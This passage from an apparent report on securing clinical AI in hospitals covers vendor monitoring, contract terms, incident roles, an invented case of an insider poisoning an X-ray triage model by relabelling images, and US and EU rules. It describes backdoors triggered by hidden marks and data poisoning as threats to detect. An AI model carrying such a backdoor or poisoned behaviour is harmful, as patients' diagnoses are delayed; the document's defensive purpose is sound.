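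With either method, the owner has to choose the test images before the dispute. Otherwise, anyone could find 100 images on which two unrelated models happen to agree and present them as proof. To show that it chose the images in advance, the hospital could give an independent party a dated hash of the images and expected answers when it finishes the model. It would also need access to the suspicious product, but a thief who uses the copy only to rehearse attacks will never sell it.

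## What can a hospital watch when a vendor runs the model?

A hospital that buys a model can monitor its answers, but it usually can't see the training data, the parameters or the vendor's logs. Most of the stronger checks for poisoning and theft need at least one of these. The hospital can partly compensate by testing the model from outside and negotiating a contract that requires the vendor to disclose what such tests can't show.

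Suppose the hospital replaces its own triage model with a commercial product. The vendor might install it on a server in the hospital, or host it in a data centre and have the hospital send each X-ray over the internet. The details depend on the product and the contract, but the hospital could typically see the following:

| | Built in-house | Installed locally by a vendor | Reached over the internet |
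|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Yes | Only the vendor's description | Only the vendor's description |
| Parameters | Yes | Rarely, since vendors may encrypt them | No |
| Hash of the model file | Yes | Usually | No |
| Inputs and outputs for its own patients | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it saves them |
| Who opened the model file | Yes | On its own server only | No |
| Queries from other customers | None exist | No | No |
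| Earlier versions | Yes, if it kept them | If the licence allows | Only if the vendor keeps them running |
| When the model changed | Yes | From the hash | From version notices and test results |

With a local installation, the hospital can compare the model file's hash with the hash of another customer's copy of the same version, even if the vendor has encrypted the file. If the hashes differ, someone may have altered one of the files, although some vendors may give each customer a slightly different file for licensing reasons.

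### Testing from outside

The simplest test is to rerun the same X-rays every night and look for changed scores. Twenty images are enough to reveal most retrainings, because retraining usually shifts nearly every score a little. If all the scores change overnight and the vendor hasn't announced an update, the hospital should ask what happened.

This test can reveal changes that version notices miss, because an intruder can replace the model file without changing the version number. But it would miss tampering that only affects images with a trigger, such as a few extra lines of code in the wrapper program that lower the score whenever a particular mark appears.

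After each announced update, the hospital should test the model on a larger set of images that its radiologists have labelled. If the update makes the model fail on one patient in 1,000, a random set of 500 images has a 39% chance of including such a patient, and a set of 3,000 has a 95% chance. These figures apply only to faults that ordinary patients' images can trigger, not to a backdoor triggered by a secret mark.

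Testing a hosted model also reveals the test images to the vendor. If the vendor adds them to its training data, the model may do well on them without improving on other images. An intruder on the vendor's servers could recognise images that return every night and send them to a clean copy of the model. The hospital can make this harder by mixing test images with its normal traffic and keeping a second set that it rarely uses. It must also keep the test results out of patients' records.

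A language model's answers vary, so the hospital has to compare rates. It could write 300 different cases and count how many answers recommend a dangerous drug combination before and after an update. Even if none do, the true rate for similar cases could still be about 1%.

A hospital can use the same control charts and drift statistics for a vendor's product as for an in-house model, because they need only inputs and outputs. Finding the cause of an alarm is harder, because the vendor may have switched off the previous version, which the hospital would need for comparison. The hospital should at least save a random sample of images and their scores every month, so that it can later rerun the images and check whether the scores have changed.

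An independent tester could do more if the vendor gave it access to the parameters and training data, and one examination could serve every customer. The result would apply only to the version tested, so each update would make it less useful. It also wouldn't prove that the version was clean.

### What the contract could require

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide*, published in April 2026, covers the process from choosing a vendor to leaving it. The guide is voluntary, and its contributors came from hospitals, insurers and manufacturers such as Philips and Boston Scientific. It includes sample clauses on 17 subjects, many with bracketed numbers for the two sides to negotiate.

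On data lineage, the Council recommends asking the vendor where the training data came from, how it checks their quality, and whether it can trace data from the source to the model's output. It also recommends asking which controls prevent poisoning. A hospital can't verify the answers without seeing the data, but it can check a list of sources against warnings about poisoned datasets.

The Council recommends that hospitals obtain an AI bill of materials, or equivalent documents, that lists the model's dependencies and any outside AI services. The vendor should also tell the hospital about changes to its own suppliers, and the hospital should be able to reject particular subcontractors. Some hospitals also need to examine products they already have, because vendors have added AI to medical devices and record systems through routine updates that triggered no new assessment.

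The Council suggests that vendors give at least 30 days' notice of updates, or 72 hours for urgent security patches, with detailed release notes. The sample clause lets the hospital try every update in a test environment first, delay or reject it, and get the vendor's help returning to the previous version. These terms suit a locally installed product, but a hosted model may serve hundreds of customers at once, so one hospital can refuse an update only if the vendor keeps the old version running. Delaying a security patch also leaves the flaw open for longer.

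The Council warns that major vendors' updates often reset customers' settings to the defaults, and it advises hospitals to treat each update as "a potential point of failure until proven otherwise". If an update reset the triage product's flagging threshold, the effect could look like drift or poisoning, so the hospital should check its settings before looking for an attacker.

The sample monitoring clause requires the vendor to watch for drift continuously and notify the hospital within 48 hours if performance falls by more than an agreed amount. The vendor must also revalidate the model after every update, and at least once a year for systems in the top two of the Council's four risk classes, which include AI-driven triage. To measure accuracy, the vendor needs confirmed diagnoses, which the hospital has, but another sample clause forbids the vendor to use the hospital's data to "validate"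 a model without written consent. A hospital that adopts both clauses should therefore give written consent for the vendor to use its data for monitoring only.

The Council's guide gives varying deadlines for reporting incidents. One passage gives 24 to 48 hours as an example for security incidents, and another gives 2 to 24 hours depending on severity. The sample clause requires notice within two hours for critical incidents and 24 hours for others. It covers model failures and performance anomalies as well as break-ins. A separate clause for the patient data agreement gives the vendor two days after discovery to report the theft of a model that may contain patient data.

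A short deadline helps only once the vendor knows about the incident, so the vendor can meet a two-hour deadline even if a backdoor went unnoticed for a year. Terms that require the vendor to hand over system logs, help with the investigation and restore a known good version may be more valuable. After a serious break-in, the hospital could also keep the product disconnected until an independent test finds no remaining threat.

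The Council recommends that vendors give at least 12 to 18 months' notice before discontinuing a product. But its sample termination clause would let either side end the contract for convenience with 90 days' notice, so a hospital that copies the clause unchanged could lose the product much sooner. A vendor may also have little choice if its product depends on another company's language model and that company retires the model.

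After the contract ends, the vendor should return the hospital's data within 30 days, destroy its own copies and any model that contains the data, and certify that it has done so. This protects patients' privacy but could destroy evidence of an undiscovered attack, so the hospital should export the model's past outputs, version history, access logs and records of clinicians' overrides before the vendor deletes anything.

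### One supplier, many hospitals

A single poisoned update could reach every customer of a popular product. The vendor itself could be responsible, as with Practice Fusion. Buying from two vendors may not help, because both may have built their products on the same pretrained network. In October 2025, the Council released a toolkit for mapping such shared dependencies. Rural Health Information Hub's *Cybersecurity for Rural Healthcare Facilities* lists the toolkit among its resources for small hospitals.

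Each hospital might see too few cases to notice the harm. A hospital with two confirmed cases a month in a particular patient group would need almost three years to collect the 69 cases required to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Fifty such hospitals would together have 100 cases a month and could detect the fall in about three weeks.

Pooling is even more useful for a rare trigger. Suppose 200 hospitals use the triage product, and a backdoor makes each of them miss one collapsed lung every two years on average. Only about three of the hospitals would see three or more such misses in the same year, and even those hospitals might attribute the misses to chance. Together, the 200 hospitals would have about 100 cases a year. If radiologists could compare those images, they would be much more likely to notice the same mark in one corner of each.

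By pooling reports, hospitals can also distinguish a local fault from a fault in the product. Suppose 40 hospitals have installed an update, another 40 haven't, and the share of flagged X-rays falls only in the first group. The update is the likely cause, since new scanners or a mild winter would probably have affected both groups. The hospitals would still have to find out whether someone had poisoned the update or the vendor had merely raised the threshold for flagging an X-ray.

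The vendor is in the best position to see such a pattern because it receives complaints from every customer, but it also has reasons to keep quiet. The hospitals therefore need a way to share information without the vendor, which the Council's sample contract could hinder. The contract treats the vendor's security assessments and performance benchmarks as confidential and allows disclosure only to employees and contractors who need to know. The suggested duration is five years after the contract ends. A separate clause protects the duty to report safety events to regulators, but neither clause mentions other customers or information-sharing bodies such as Health-ISAC.

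A hospital's own test results may not count as the vendor's confidential information, but a cautious lawyer might advise against sharing them. The hospital could avoid this problem by adding a contract exception that lets it share test results and suspected faults with other customers and information-sharing bodies. It could also require the vendor to alert every customer when several report similar faults.

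### How much should a vendor reveal?

Vendors have good reasons to withhold some details and to control when customers update. A competitor could use the parameters or training methods to build a rival product. Someone who stole the parameters from a poorly protected hospital could use them to test attacks that would work on every other customer. The training data may contain other hospitals' patient records, which the vendor may have no right to share. If each of 200 customers could delay updates, the vendor would have to maintain many old versions, some with known flaws.

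The hospital can argue for access because it is responsible for its patients' care, while the vendor decides what the hospital learns about the product. Without the name and version of the pretrained network, the hospital can't tell whether a public warning applies to its product. It also can't run the detectors that search training images for poisoning, so it has to trust that the vendor has run them.

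Vendors have the strongest case for withholding parameters and raw training data, which most hospitals don't have the staff to examine anyway. Their case is much weaker for withholding the names of components, the sources of training data, the dates of updates and prompt notice of incidents. An attacker could use a component list to work out which pretrained network to target, so a vendor can reasonably insist on sharing the list only in confidence. But if a vendor refuses to provide even this much, the hospital can't act on most warnings and should count the refusal against the product when choosing one.

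The Council's sample clause allows an independent auditor to examine the more sensitive material under a confidentiality agreement, with 30 days' notice. For systems in the highest risk class, the vendor would also provide a yearly SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's security controls over several months. The report is useful evidence of how well the vendor protects its systems, but it isn't a test for backdoors.

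The same sample contract forbids the customer to reverse engineer the product or "attempt to extract the AI model". A hospital that sends thousands of altered X-rays to search for triggers could appear to be doing that, and the vendor might block its account. The hospital should therefore get written permission for such tests before it signs.

### What a small hospital can do

Small hospitals depend heavily on vendors and have the least capacity to check them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *On the Edge* (2025) describes small, rural and similarly stretched US providers as "only marginally prepared" for cyber threats. The Council's task group had interviewed 42 executives of such providers in 31 states, according to TechTarget. HIT Consultant reports that the Council also found that only 14% of healthcare organisations consider their IT security teams fully staffed.

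The evidence on monitoring comes mainly from companies that sell security products and benefit from alarming results. Paubox's *Shadow AI multiplies the risk of existing email gaps* (2026) reports that 85% of healthcare IT leaders suspect staff of using unauthorised AI tools, but only 26% can see that use. In November, Geller reported that a study by the security firm DNSFilter concluded that healthcare providers recognise some of the risks but don't do enough to make sure their AI tools work properly. Both findings are plausible, but neither measures how often a hospital misses a faulty model.

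On 26 October 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the US health department launched Project Lifeline 250, a pilot for rural hospitals in South Carolina (Geller (2026), *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). Companies including Microsoft, Cisco and Zscaler provide free services for six months. The national cyber director described three tasks: defending hospital networks, supplying backup devices so hospitals can keep providing critical care after an attack, and replacing old or high-risk devices (Starks (2026), *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*).

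None of these tasks involves checking AI models, although a better-defended network would make it harder for an intruder to reach a locally installed model. According to Starks, the office has not said what will happen after the six months. A hospital that comes to rely on the free services could lose them in April 2027. The pilot may have wider effects because it is also evaluating tools for use across the country (Muoio, 2026, *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*).

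The Coalition for Health AI's work group also wants to reach rural hospitals. The coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said it would be a failure if the guidance were written only for experts at leading academic centres and well-resourced urban hospitals, according to DHI's *CHAI launches work group to write healthcare cybersecurity playbooks* (2026). Randy Arvay of Duke Health, one of the group's leaders, said the group aimed to give practical advice that doesn't require huge spending. Arvay also counts third-party risks among the top concerns, so the playbooks may cover vendors' AI. Hughes reported that the group planned to publish the playbooks and a tool for assessing AI cyber risks by the end of 2026. As of early December, there was no public sign of either.

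The Council also urges the government to subsidise managed security services, according to SC Magazine UK's *Rural Health Providers Urgently Need Cybersecurity Support*. An outside security company could watch a small hospital's network around the clock, but it probably wouldn't notice if the triage product started missing collapsed lungs.

A small hospital needs a few checks that take little time. Fixed test images are a good choice because they work equally well however few patients the hospital has. Weekly counts of flagged X-rays are less useful when volume is low. If the hospital takes 100 X-rays a week and the product normally flags six, chance alone moves the count by two or three, so a drop to four is within normal variation. The hospital would need about ten weeks to collect as much evidence as a hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a week collects in one.

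The Council advises small and rural hospitals to focus on a baseline set of questions rather than all 69 in its guide. For a triage product, a sensible minimum would be to ask where the model and its training data came from, how the vendor announces changes, how soon it reports incidents, and whether the hospital can return to the previous version. One named person could keep the answers, run the test images after every update, and compare the results with those of neighbouring hospitals that use the same product.

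A small hospital may have little power to change a vendor's standard contract. It could ask for the terms a larger customer already has, or negotiate jointly with other hospitals in the region. The hospitals could also share the cost of a labelled test set, but each should keep some images of its own in case the shared set leaks.

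## Who decides what happens when an alert arrives?

A security team can judge an intrusion and a clinical committee can judge how much switching off a model would harm patients, but neither can judge both. A hospital therefore has to decide in advance who may act alone, whom they must consult, and how much evidence is enough to act.

Suppose that at two in the morning an analyst in the security operations centre sees an unfamiliar account log in to the server that runs the X-ray triage model. The analyst knows how to disconnect the server, but probably doesn't know that one radiologist is covering the night with 80 unread X-rays and that, without the model's ranking, a patient with a collapsed lung could wait for hours. The members of the clinical committee would understand that danger, but they meet once a month. They might also ask IT staff to restart the server, which would erase any evidence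 in its memory.

### What the Council recommends

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's voluntary *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide*, released on 1 June 2026, assigns these decisions to particular jobs. In an AI incident, the chief information security officer is accountable for security and the chief medical officer for clinical safety. Security and IT staff detect the problem and, if necessary, switch the model off. The chief medical officer is accountable for finding out which patients it affected. The chief information security officer and the hospital's lawyer are accountable for the evidence. The head of the AI programme and the lawyer are accountable for retesting the model and notifying regulators.

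This division makes two people accountable for deciding whether to shut the model down, and they may disagree. The Council recommends putting patient safety first and rejecting any tool with an unresolved security risk that could harm patients, however useful the tool is. This works for purchasing decisions, but during an incident both running the model and stopping it can harm patients, so the principle doesn't determine which to choose. Either officer can take the dispute to senior executives, but that is slow overnight. The Council also wants more than one person to authorise high-impact shutdowns, which makes it harder for an intruder to turn off the triage but requires the hospital to keep two people on call.

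The Council suggests that hospitals with fewer than 200 beds use an existing committee to support these officers, those with 200 to 500 beds set up a subcommittee, and larger ones create a dedicated committee. In each case, clinicians must have authority over decisions that affect care, not just an advisory role.

The Council also expects every hospital to keep an inventory that lists each AI system's owner, vendor, data, connections and level of risk. During an incident, the owner's name may be the most useful entry because the analyst needs to know whom to phone. The inventory also shows which other models were trained on the same archive.

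The Council sorts AI into five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the AI does | The Council's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Supports a person who keeps full control | Clinical alerts |
| 2. Augmented | Does complex work that a person must approve | Radiology AI that flags anomalies |
| 3. Partial autonomy | Makes limited decisions while a person supervises | Triage bots |
| 4. High autonomy | Acts alone and passes on exceptional cases | Automated supply chain |
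| 5. Full autonomy | Works without human oversight | None yet in clinical care |

The X-ray model could be level 2 or level 3. A radiologist reads every image, but nobody approves the new order of the reading list before it takes effect. The level affects the model's risk rating because the Council also scores each system from 0 to 3 on five questions, one of them about autonomy. The other four could reasonably total 7 points: two each for moderate danger to patients, influence on decisions and identifiable patient data, and one for possible bias. Level 2 would add one point, making the total 8 and the risk "medium", while level 3 would add two, making the total 9 and the risk "high".

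A hospital must have a maturity score of at least 4 out of 5 before anyone deploys a high-risk system there. The Council scores maturity on three subjects (the governance framework, regulation, and the use of recognised standards) and takes the lowest score as the overall result. A score of 1 means the hospital hasn't started, 3 means it consistently follows a documented process, and 5 means it continuously improves that process. The scores must be based on documented practice, not plans. None of them directly measures how quickly the hospital can take a model out of use, so a hospital could score well and still respond slowly to an alert.

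The Council recommends setting monitoring limits in advance and formally reviewing any model that crosses them. Clinicians should have an easy way to report wrong outputs, separate from ordinary IT requests, and security software should send AI alerts to someone qualified to assess them. The Council's incident playbook template lists "Accuracy drop >X%" as a sign of model failure, but each hospital has to choose its own X.

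Goh and colleagues divide the work more broadly, in a checklist of 16 safeguards for language models. Developers document where the data and the model came from, screen inputs and filter outputs. Hospital security staff verify the documents, test for backdoors, control access and keep logs. Clinical governance evaluates performance and defines what the model may be used for, and clinicians approve high-impact actions for individual patients. Two groups share responsibility for each of four safeguards. Clinical governance and hospital security both maintain the incident response pathways, for example, so the checklist doesn't settle who makes the final decision.

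Many hospital security teams would also struggle to test for backdoors because the detectors are hard to use. Neither the Council nor Goh and colleagues report results from a hospital that has used their scheme in an incident.

### Is it safer to switch the model off?

Switching off the X-ray triage model is usually more harmful than it looks. Suppose the hospital finds 20 collapsed lungs a week and an X-ray waits four hours on average to be read. The model flags 6% of X-rays, and radiologists read those within half an hour on average. The ranking doesn't change the total amount of reading, so the unflagged X-rays wait slightly longer, about 4.2 hours.

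| Situation | Share of collapsed lungs flagged | Combined wait of the 20 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 90% | 17 hours |
| Previous version, slightly out of date | 88% | 19 hours |
| Corrupted model | 75% | 29 hours |
| No triage | – | 80 hours |
| Corrupted model that flags no collapsed lungs | 0% | 84 hours |

For patients with a collapsed lung, a corrupted model that still flags 75% of cases is much better than no model. Even a model that flags none of them is only slightly worse than no model, because an unflagged X-ray waits 13 minutes longer than it would if X-rays were read in order of arrival.

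The comparison has limits. An attacker could make the model flag hundreds of healthy patients, which would make everyone else wait much longer. A backdoor could target particular people, and an average would hide the danger to them. Radiologists might also read an unflagged image less carefully. Hours of waiting are only a rough measure of harm, since one patient who waits ten hours may be in more danger than ten who wait one hour each.

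The answer would be different for a model that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. If someone corrupted it, a collapsed lung might go unnoticed until the patient got worse, while switching it off would mainly take up more of radiologists' time. A security team that switched off every suspicious model would be right to stop this one, but would often be wrong to stop the triage model.

If the previous version of the triage model is clean, going back to it needs much less evidence than stopping the model. If the new version is sound, going back loses the hospital two percentage points of sensitivity. If the new version is corrupted, going back gains it 13 points. Let *p* be the probability that the new version is corrupted. Going back is worthwhile if 13*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* is greater than 2/15, or about 13%.

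### Thresholds to agree on in advance

Josephson (2026), in *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue*, recommends deciding beforehand who can isolate a service, what evidence would justify it, and how to review the decision as information improves. Nobody on duty at night will calculate *p*, so the hospital should turn it into events that staff can recognise. For the triage model, the agreement might look like this:

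| What staff see | First action | Who can order it alone |
|---|---|---|
| One collapsed lung that the model missed and that waited over four hours | Review the image the same day | Any radiologist |
| Ten or more misses among 40 collapsed lungs | Warn radiologists, then roll back if the previous version passes its checks | Duty radiologist for the warning, head of radiology for the rollback |
| Misses concentrated in one group of patients | Restrict the model by moving that group's X-rays to the top of the list | Head of radiology |
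| A model file whose hash matches no approved version | Disconnect the server and start a verified copy elsewhere | Security analyst, who phones the duty radiologist first |

The second threshold comes from the model's normal performance. A model that misses 10% of collapsed lungs would miss four of 40 on average. Chance alone would produce ten or more misses about once in 200 two-week periods, or once every seven or eight years. A limit of eight misses would catch smaller problems but cause a false alarm about once a year.

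The analyst needs less evidence than the others to act alone because a file that nobody approved could do anything, including attack other systems. The phone call still matters because, if no verified copy is ready, the radiologist needs a minute to rearrange the reading list before the rankings disappear.

### A rise in missed collapsed lungs

The following incident is invented. Two weeks after the model's quarterly retraining, a radiologist finds a collapsed lung on an X-ray. The model hadn't flagged the X-ray, and it had waited six hours. The radiologist reports the incident through the patient safety system.

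A clinician could plausibly be the first to notice a problem. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after deployment in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US medical device regulator. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

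The patient safety officer decides whether this is one bad case or an incident. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests that senior clinicians and safety teams judge severity by scale, persistence and clinical impact. The officer finds that the model has missed ten of the 40 collapsed lungs since the retraining. The misses occurred in both weeks, and each delayed a diagnosis by hours. That crosses the agreed threshold, so the officer opens an incident and calls the head of radiology and the security analyst, though nobody has any evidence of an attack yet.

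The duty radiologist immediately puts a notice on the reading list telling colleagues not to treat a missing flag as reassurance. The radiologist needs no further approval to do this because a mistaken warning does little harm.

The analyst then decides what to preserve. The Council advises saving the model's parameters, configuration and logs before anyone repairs anything. The analyst copies these, along with the model's recent scores and the training labels, and records the hash of each copy. The analyst also stops the firewall logs from being deleted automatically after two weeks. Copying the server's whole disk takes hours, and patients shouldn't have to wait for it, so the IT staff prepare the previous version on a spare machine and leave the original server untouched.

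Meanwhile, a data scientist runs both versions on the ten missed X-rays. The new version misses all ten again, so the server has been running the version the hospital approved. The previous version flags six, and the other four show very small collapses that either version would probably have missed. These results point to the retraining as the cause, but not yet to an attack.

The head of radiology, acting for the chief medical officer, now chooses between four options. The warning is already in place, but it doesn't move anyone up the list. Restricting the model wouldn't help, because the six patients have nothing in common. Stopping it would make all 20 patients a week wait their turn. Going back to the previous version is best if the analyst can vouch for it. The analyst confirms that its hash matches the record and that it comes from a backup the training machine couldn't change. The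 rollback takes place that afternoon, about five hours after the report.

### If there is no safe version to go back to

If there were no trustworthy earlier version, the head of radiology would have to choose between using a suspect model and using none. If only waiting times mattered, the model should stay on with a warning, because it still flags 75% of collapsed lungs. If the analyst found that an intruder could still change the model or the server, turning the model off would be safer, because nobody could rely on the 75% figure.

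Reading X-rays in order of arrival is the simplest fallback but not the best. Radiographers could mark those that look urgent, and emergency doctors could phone about patients who are short of breath. If half the X-rays showing collapsed lungs moved to the top of the list this way, the combined wait would fall from 80 hours to about 47.

These habits may have faded while the model was doing the work. The Council calls this skill atrophy and recommends testing each fallback at least once a year with the staff who would use it. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) also warns that a language model is difficult to take offline when staff have lost skills, even after someone has detected a problem.

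A fallback can fail for technical reasons too. Josephson points out that a backup is little help if it needs the same login service that has failed. ASPR refers hospitals to guidance on keeping their downtime procedures up to date.

Radiologists also need to know that the model is off, because otherwise they could mistake an X-ray without a flag for one the model rated "not urgent". *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an imaging system that tells radiologists when AI results are unavailable for a case. It's unclear whether the example comes from a real hospital.

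### The patients already affected

The chief medical officer is accountable for the patient review, which shouldn't wait for the security investigation. The faulty version scored about 2,000 X-rays in two weeks. A clinical team first checks whether the delay harmed any of the ten patients with missed collapsed lungs and whether they need further treatment.

The team also looks for missed cases that nobody knows about yet. A radiologist read every X-ray, but may have read some less carefully because the flag was missing. The data scientist runs the previous version on all the X-rays that the faulty version didn't flag. If it flags 40, including the six known cases, a second radiologist can reread the other 34 in less than half an hour. This check will miss any collapsed lung that neither version flags, so the team also rereads a random sample of the remaining X-rays.

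The chief medical officer then decides what to tell patients, based on the clinical review and advice from the hospital's lawyer. This decision doesn't require proof of an attack. All ten patients had a delayed diagnosis, and their own doctors should tell them so and explain that software had given their X-rays a low priority. This includes the four whom the previous version would not have flagged, because they waited just as long as the other six and the hospital can't be certain what would have happened to any individual patient. Reports to regulators follow separate rules and deadlines.

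If the investigation takes weeks, the doctors can tell patients that the cause is still unknown and arrange to speak to them again. Mentioning an attack too early could frighten patients, and the claim could turn out to be false, but if the doctors wait until they are certain, patients might hear about the incident from someone else.

### Repair and return to service

The log of label changes has the explanation. In the month before the retraining, one account changed 250 labels from "collapsed lung" to "no collapsed lung". The account belonged to an analyst who had left the hospital weeks earlier. A radiologist rereads 20 of the 250 images, chosen at random, and finds a collapsed lung in 19.

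An attack is now the most likely explanation, though a forgotten program could have kept running under the old account. The security chief has the account closed and investigates who used it, how, and what else it changed. The data scientists can restore the labels without knowing the motive. They also check the inventory for other models trained on the same archive.

The previous version was trained before the account made these changes, so it can stay in use while the data scientists train a replacement. The clinical team needs to review earlier months only if the security investigation finds older changes.

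Before a model returns to use, the Council wants the hospital to identify and fix the root cause, then test the model against its original benchmarks and on data from the period of the incident. The hospital's secret test set is well suited to the benchmark test. In the test on incident data, the replacement should flag most of the six X-rays that the faulty version missed and the previous version caught.

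The replacement then runs for four weeks in shadow mode, scoring every X-ray without affecting the reading list. At 20 collapsed lungs a week, this provides 80 cases, enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The committee approves the return only if the chief medical officer accepts the test results and the security chief confirms that the intruder no longer has access.

This is much slower than the rollback, which took an afternoon. Josephson reports that after the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a US medical claims processor, organisations could likewise disconnect quickly but needed much longer to gather the evidence for reconnecting. A hospital with a good earlier version in use has little reason to skip the shadow period, even under pressure to restore a popular tool.

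Under a strict reading of the Council's first condition, the model could never return to use if the hospital never finds the root cause. A sensible alternative would be to build a new model from a different pretrained network and freshly checked labels, and to treat it as a new system that needs its own approval.

If a vendor ran the model, the hospital could still warn its radiologists or ignore the rankings, but it would depend on the vendor for the rollback and most of the evidence. HealthExec's *Healthcare cybersecurity has never been so complicated—or so plannable*, which summarises the Council's guide to third-party AI, describes AI incidents as gradual, hard to detect and in need of the vendor's expertise. The hospital should therefore know in advance whom to call at the vendor, including at night.

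### Too many alerts

The ten missed cases stood out partly because the patient safety officer wasn't dealing with dozens of other alarms. At the error rates assumed earlier for a language model assistant, the input filter would wrongly flag 20 documents a day and the knowledge graph 23 answers. At five minutes each, someone would spend more than three and a half hours a day on false alarms from one product, and people in that position start closing alerts without reading them.

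Only a few alerts justify waking someone. For the triage model, these could be an unapproved model file, an unknown account opening the model file, and any access to a decoy file. All three should be rare unless something is wrong. Gradual changes, such as a small shift in image contrast, can wait for a weekly review. Clinical alerts should go to radiology and intrusion alerts to security, and the teams should share a list so that each can see whether the other has noticed something at the same time.

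The hospital should also record how each alert ended. Even after an alarm has been false 50 times in a row, up to about 6% of its alerts could still be real. If the alarm might reveal a corrupted model, that rate could justify keeping it on. Raising its threshold or requiring a second sign before it alerts anyone would be better than turning it off.

Clinicians can tire of warnings too. They stop paying attention to a notice that stays on the reading list for months, so each notice should have an end date and a person who decides whether to renew it. The Council includes alert fatigue in the clinical monitoring for which the chief medical officer or the chief medical information officer is accountable.

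### Rehearsals and Operation Vital Signs

A hospital can't know whether its plan works until people have tried it. *Healthcare sector faces persistent supply-chain security, identity management challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes a report that recommends doctors and nurses train for cyberattacks as firefighters train for major fires, even if they expect attacks to be rare. The Council recommends that hospitals hold an AI exercise at least once a year with clinical, security, privacy, legal and operational staff. It also recommends covering each of six kinds of incident at least every two years, which means an average of at least three kinds a year.

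A practical rehearsal would be most useful for the triage model. The team could give the patient safety officer ten invented reports of missed cases on a Saturday night, then time how long it takes to warn the radiologists, find the previous version and start it on a test system. This could reveal, before a real incident, that the only person who knows the backup password is on holiday. Josephson adds that staff need enough time to use a fallback and explain where it breaks, since a manual process that works for an hour may be hard to sustain for days.

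The largest recent rehearsal was Operation Vital Signs, on 21 and 22 July 2026. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* describes it as the first national tabletop exercise designed specifically for the health sector. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario without touching any real systems. Health-ISAC's *Healthcare Cyber Exercise Tops 300 Registrations as Operational Details Emerge* reports that more than 300 organisations had registered beforehand. Over 500 people attended on average, from organisations with fewer than 100 employees to more than 10,000.

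The exercise's scenario was a disruption of login systems, outside services and other digital connections that hospitals rely on. It doesn't seem to have tested AI, which the recap doesn't mention, but participants could adapt the effects to their own organisations, so some may have included an AI product. The scenario is still relevant to a hosted triage model because a failed login system could cut radiologists off from the model and lock IT staff out of the backup.

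The early lessons are general. Participants exchanged contacts and ways to get help, and they connected the disruption to patient care, legal decisions and supplies as well as IT. Their strongly positive feedback is encouraging but doesn't show that anyone would respond faster in a real incident. Earlier Health-ISAC exercises revealed specific gaps in coordination between cybersecurity and physical security teams. A gap between security staff and radiologists would matter more for the triage model, and an exercise could test for it directly.

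The organisers planned to review a full public report on Operation Vital Signs in November, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The closest thing to a published response from working hospitals is the British mammography trial by Kelly and colleagues. After two weeks, they noticed that the AI's recall rates were too high and changed its threshold. Their decision was easier than the one a hospital with a corrupted triage model would face, because their AI did not influence care and nobody suspected an attack.

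## What does the law require, and where does it restrict monitoring?

In both the United States and the European Union, manufacturers have most of the legal duties for securing clinical AI. Hospitals mainly have to protect patient data, monitor the products they use and report harm. Privacy law rarely stops a hospital from searching its own records for signs of an attack, but it slows the search and makes comparisons between hospitals much harder.

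### US rules for manufacturers

The main binding rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. It covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Before selling such a device, the manufacturer must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. The manufacturer must also have processes that keep the device reasonably secure.

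A commercial X-ray triage product would normally fall under this rule. But section 524B doesn't mention training data, so a manufacturer could comply without listing the image collections it used. The manufacturer sends the component list to the FDA, not to hospitals.

The FDA covers AI in more detail in its guidance, which doesn't bind manufacturers. A draft from January 2025 lists data poisoning and model theft among the threats to AI devices. Guidance from December 2024 explains how a manufacturer can get advance approval for planned changes to a model. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model as described without a new application. If the plan includes no check for poisoned images, the FDA won't routinely get another chance to ask for one before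 the next retraining.

Abtahi and colleagues argue that the FDA focuses on drift and neglects resistance to attacks. This fits the FDA documents they cite, which date from 2017 to 2023, but section 524B and the 2025 draft both concern deliberate attacks. Abtahi and colleagues are right that neither requires a manufacturer to test what happens when someone poisons its training data.

### US rules for hospitals

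The Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, separately requires hospitals to analyse the risks to electronic patient data, protect the data from improper alteration, log activity in the systems that hold the data, and regularly review the logs. Falsely relabelling 250 X-rays in the archive would be improper alteration, so a hospital that never checks who changes its records may already be breaking the rule. It is less clear whether the rule protects a training set from which the hospital has removed patients' identities.

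In January 2025, the US health department proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule. Hospitals would have to keep a written inventory of their technology and update it at least once a year, scan for vulnerabilities every six months, and run a yearly penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. The department also explained that HIPAA protects patient data in AI training sets and prediction models. The proposal isn't binding, so a hospital should check whether a final rule has followed and which of these terms it kept. ASPR describes the health sector's cybersecurity performance goals as voluntary, so they aren't binding either.

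### What the EU's AI Act requires against poisoning

The AI Act is more explicit about attacks on models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's consolidated version of the current text. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and confidentiality attacks. The article doesn't define confidentiality attacks, but the term presumably covers model theft and attempts to extract patient data from a model.

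The requirement for measures against data poisoning doesn't depend on who the attacker is. It should therefore cover insiders, such as an employee who relabels X-rays, even though an employee isn't obviously an unauthorised third party.

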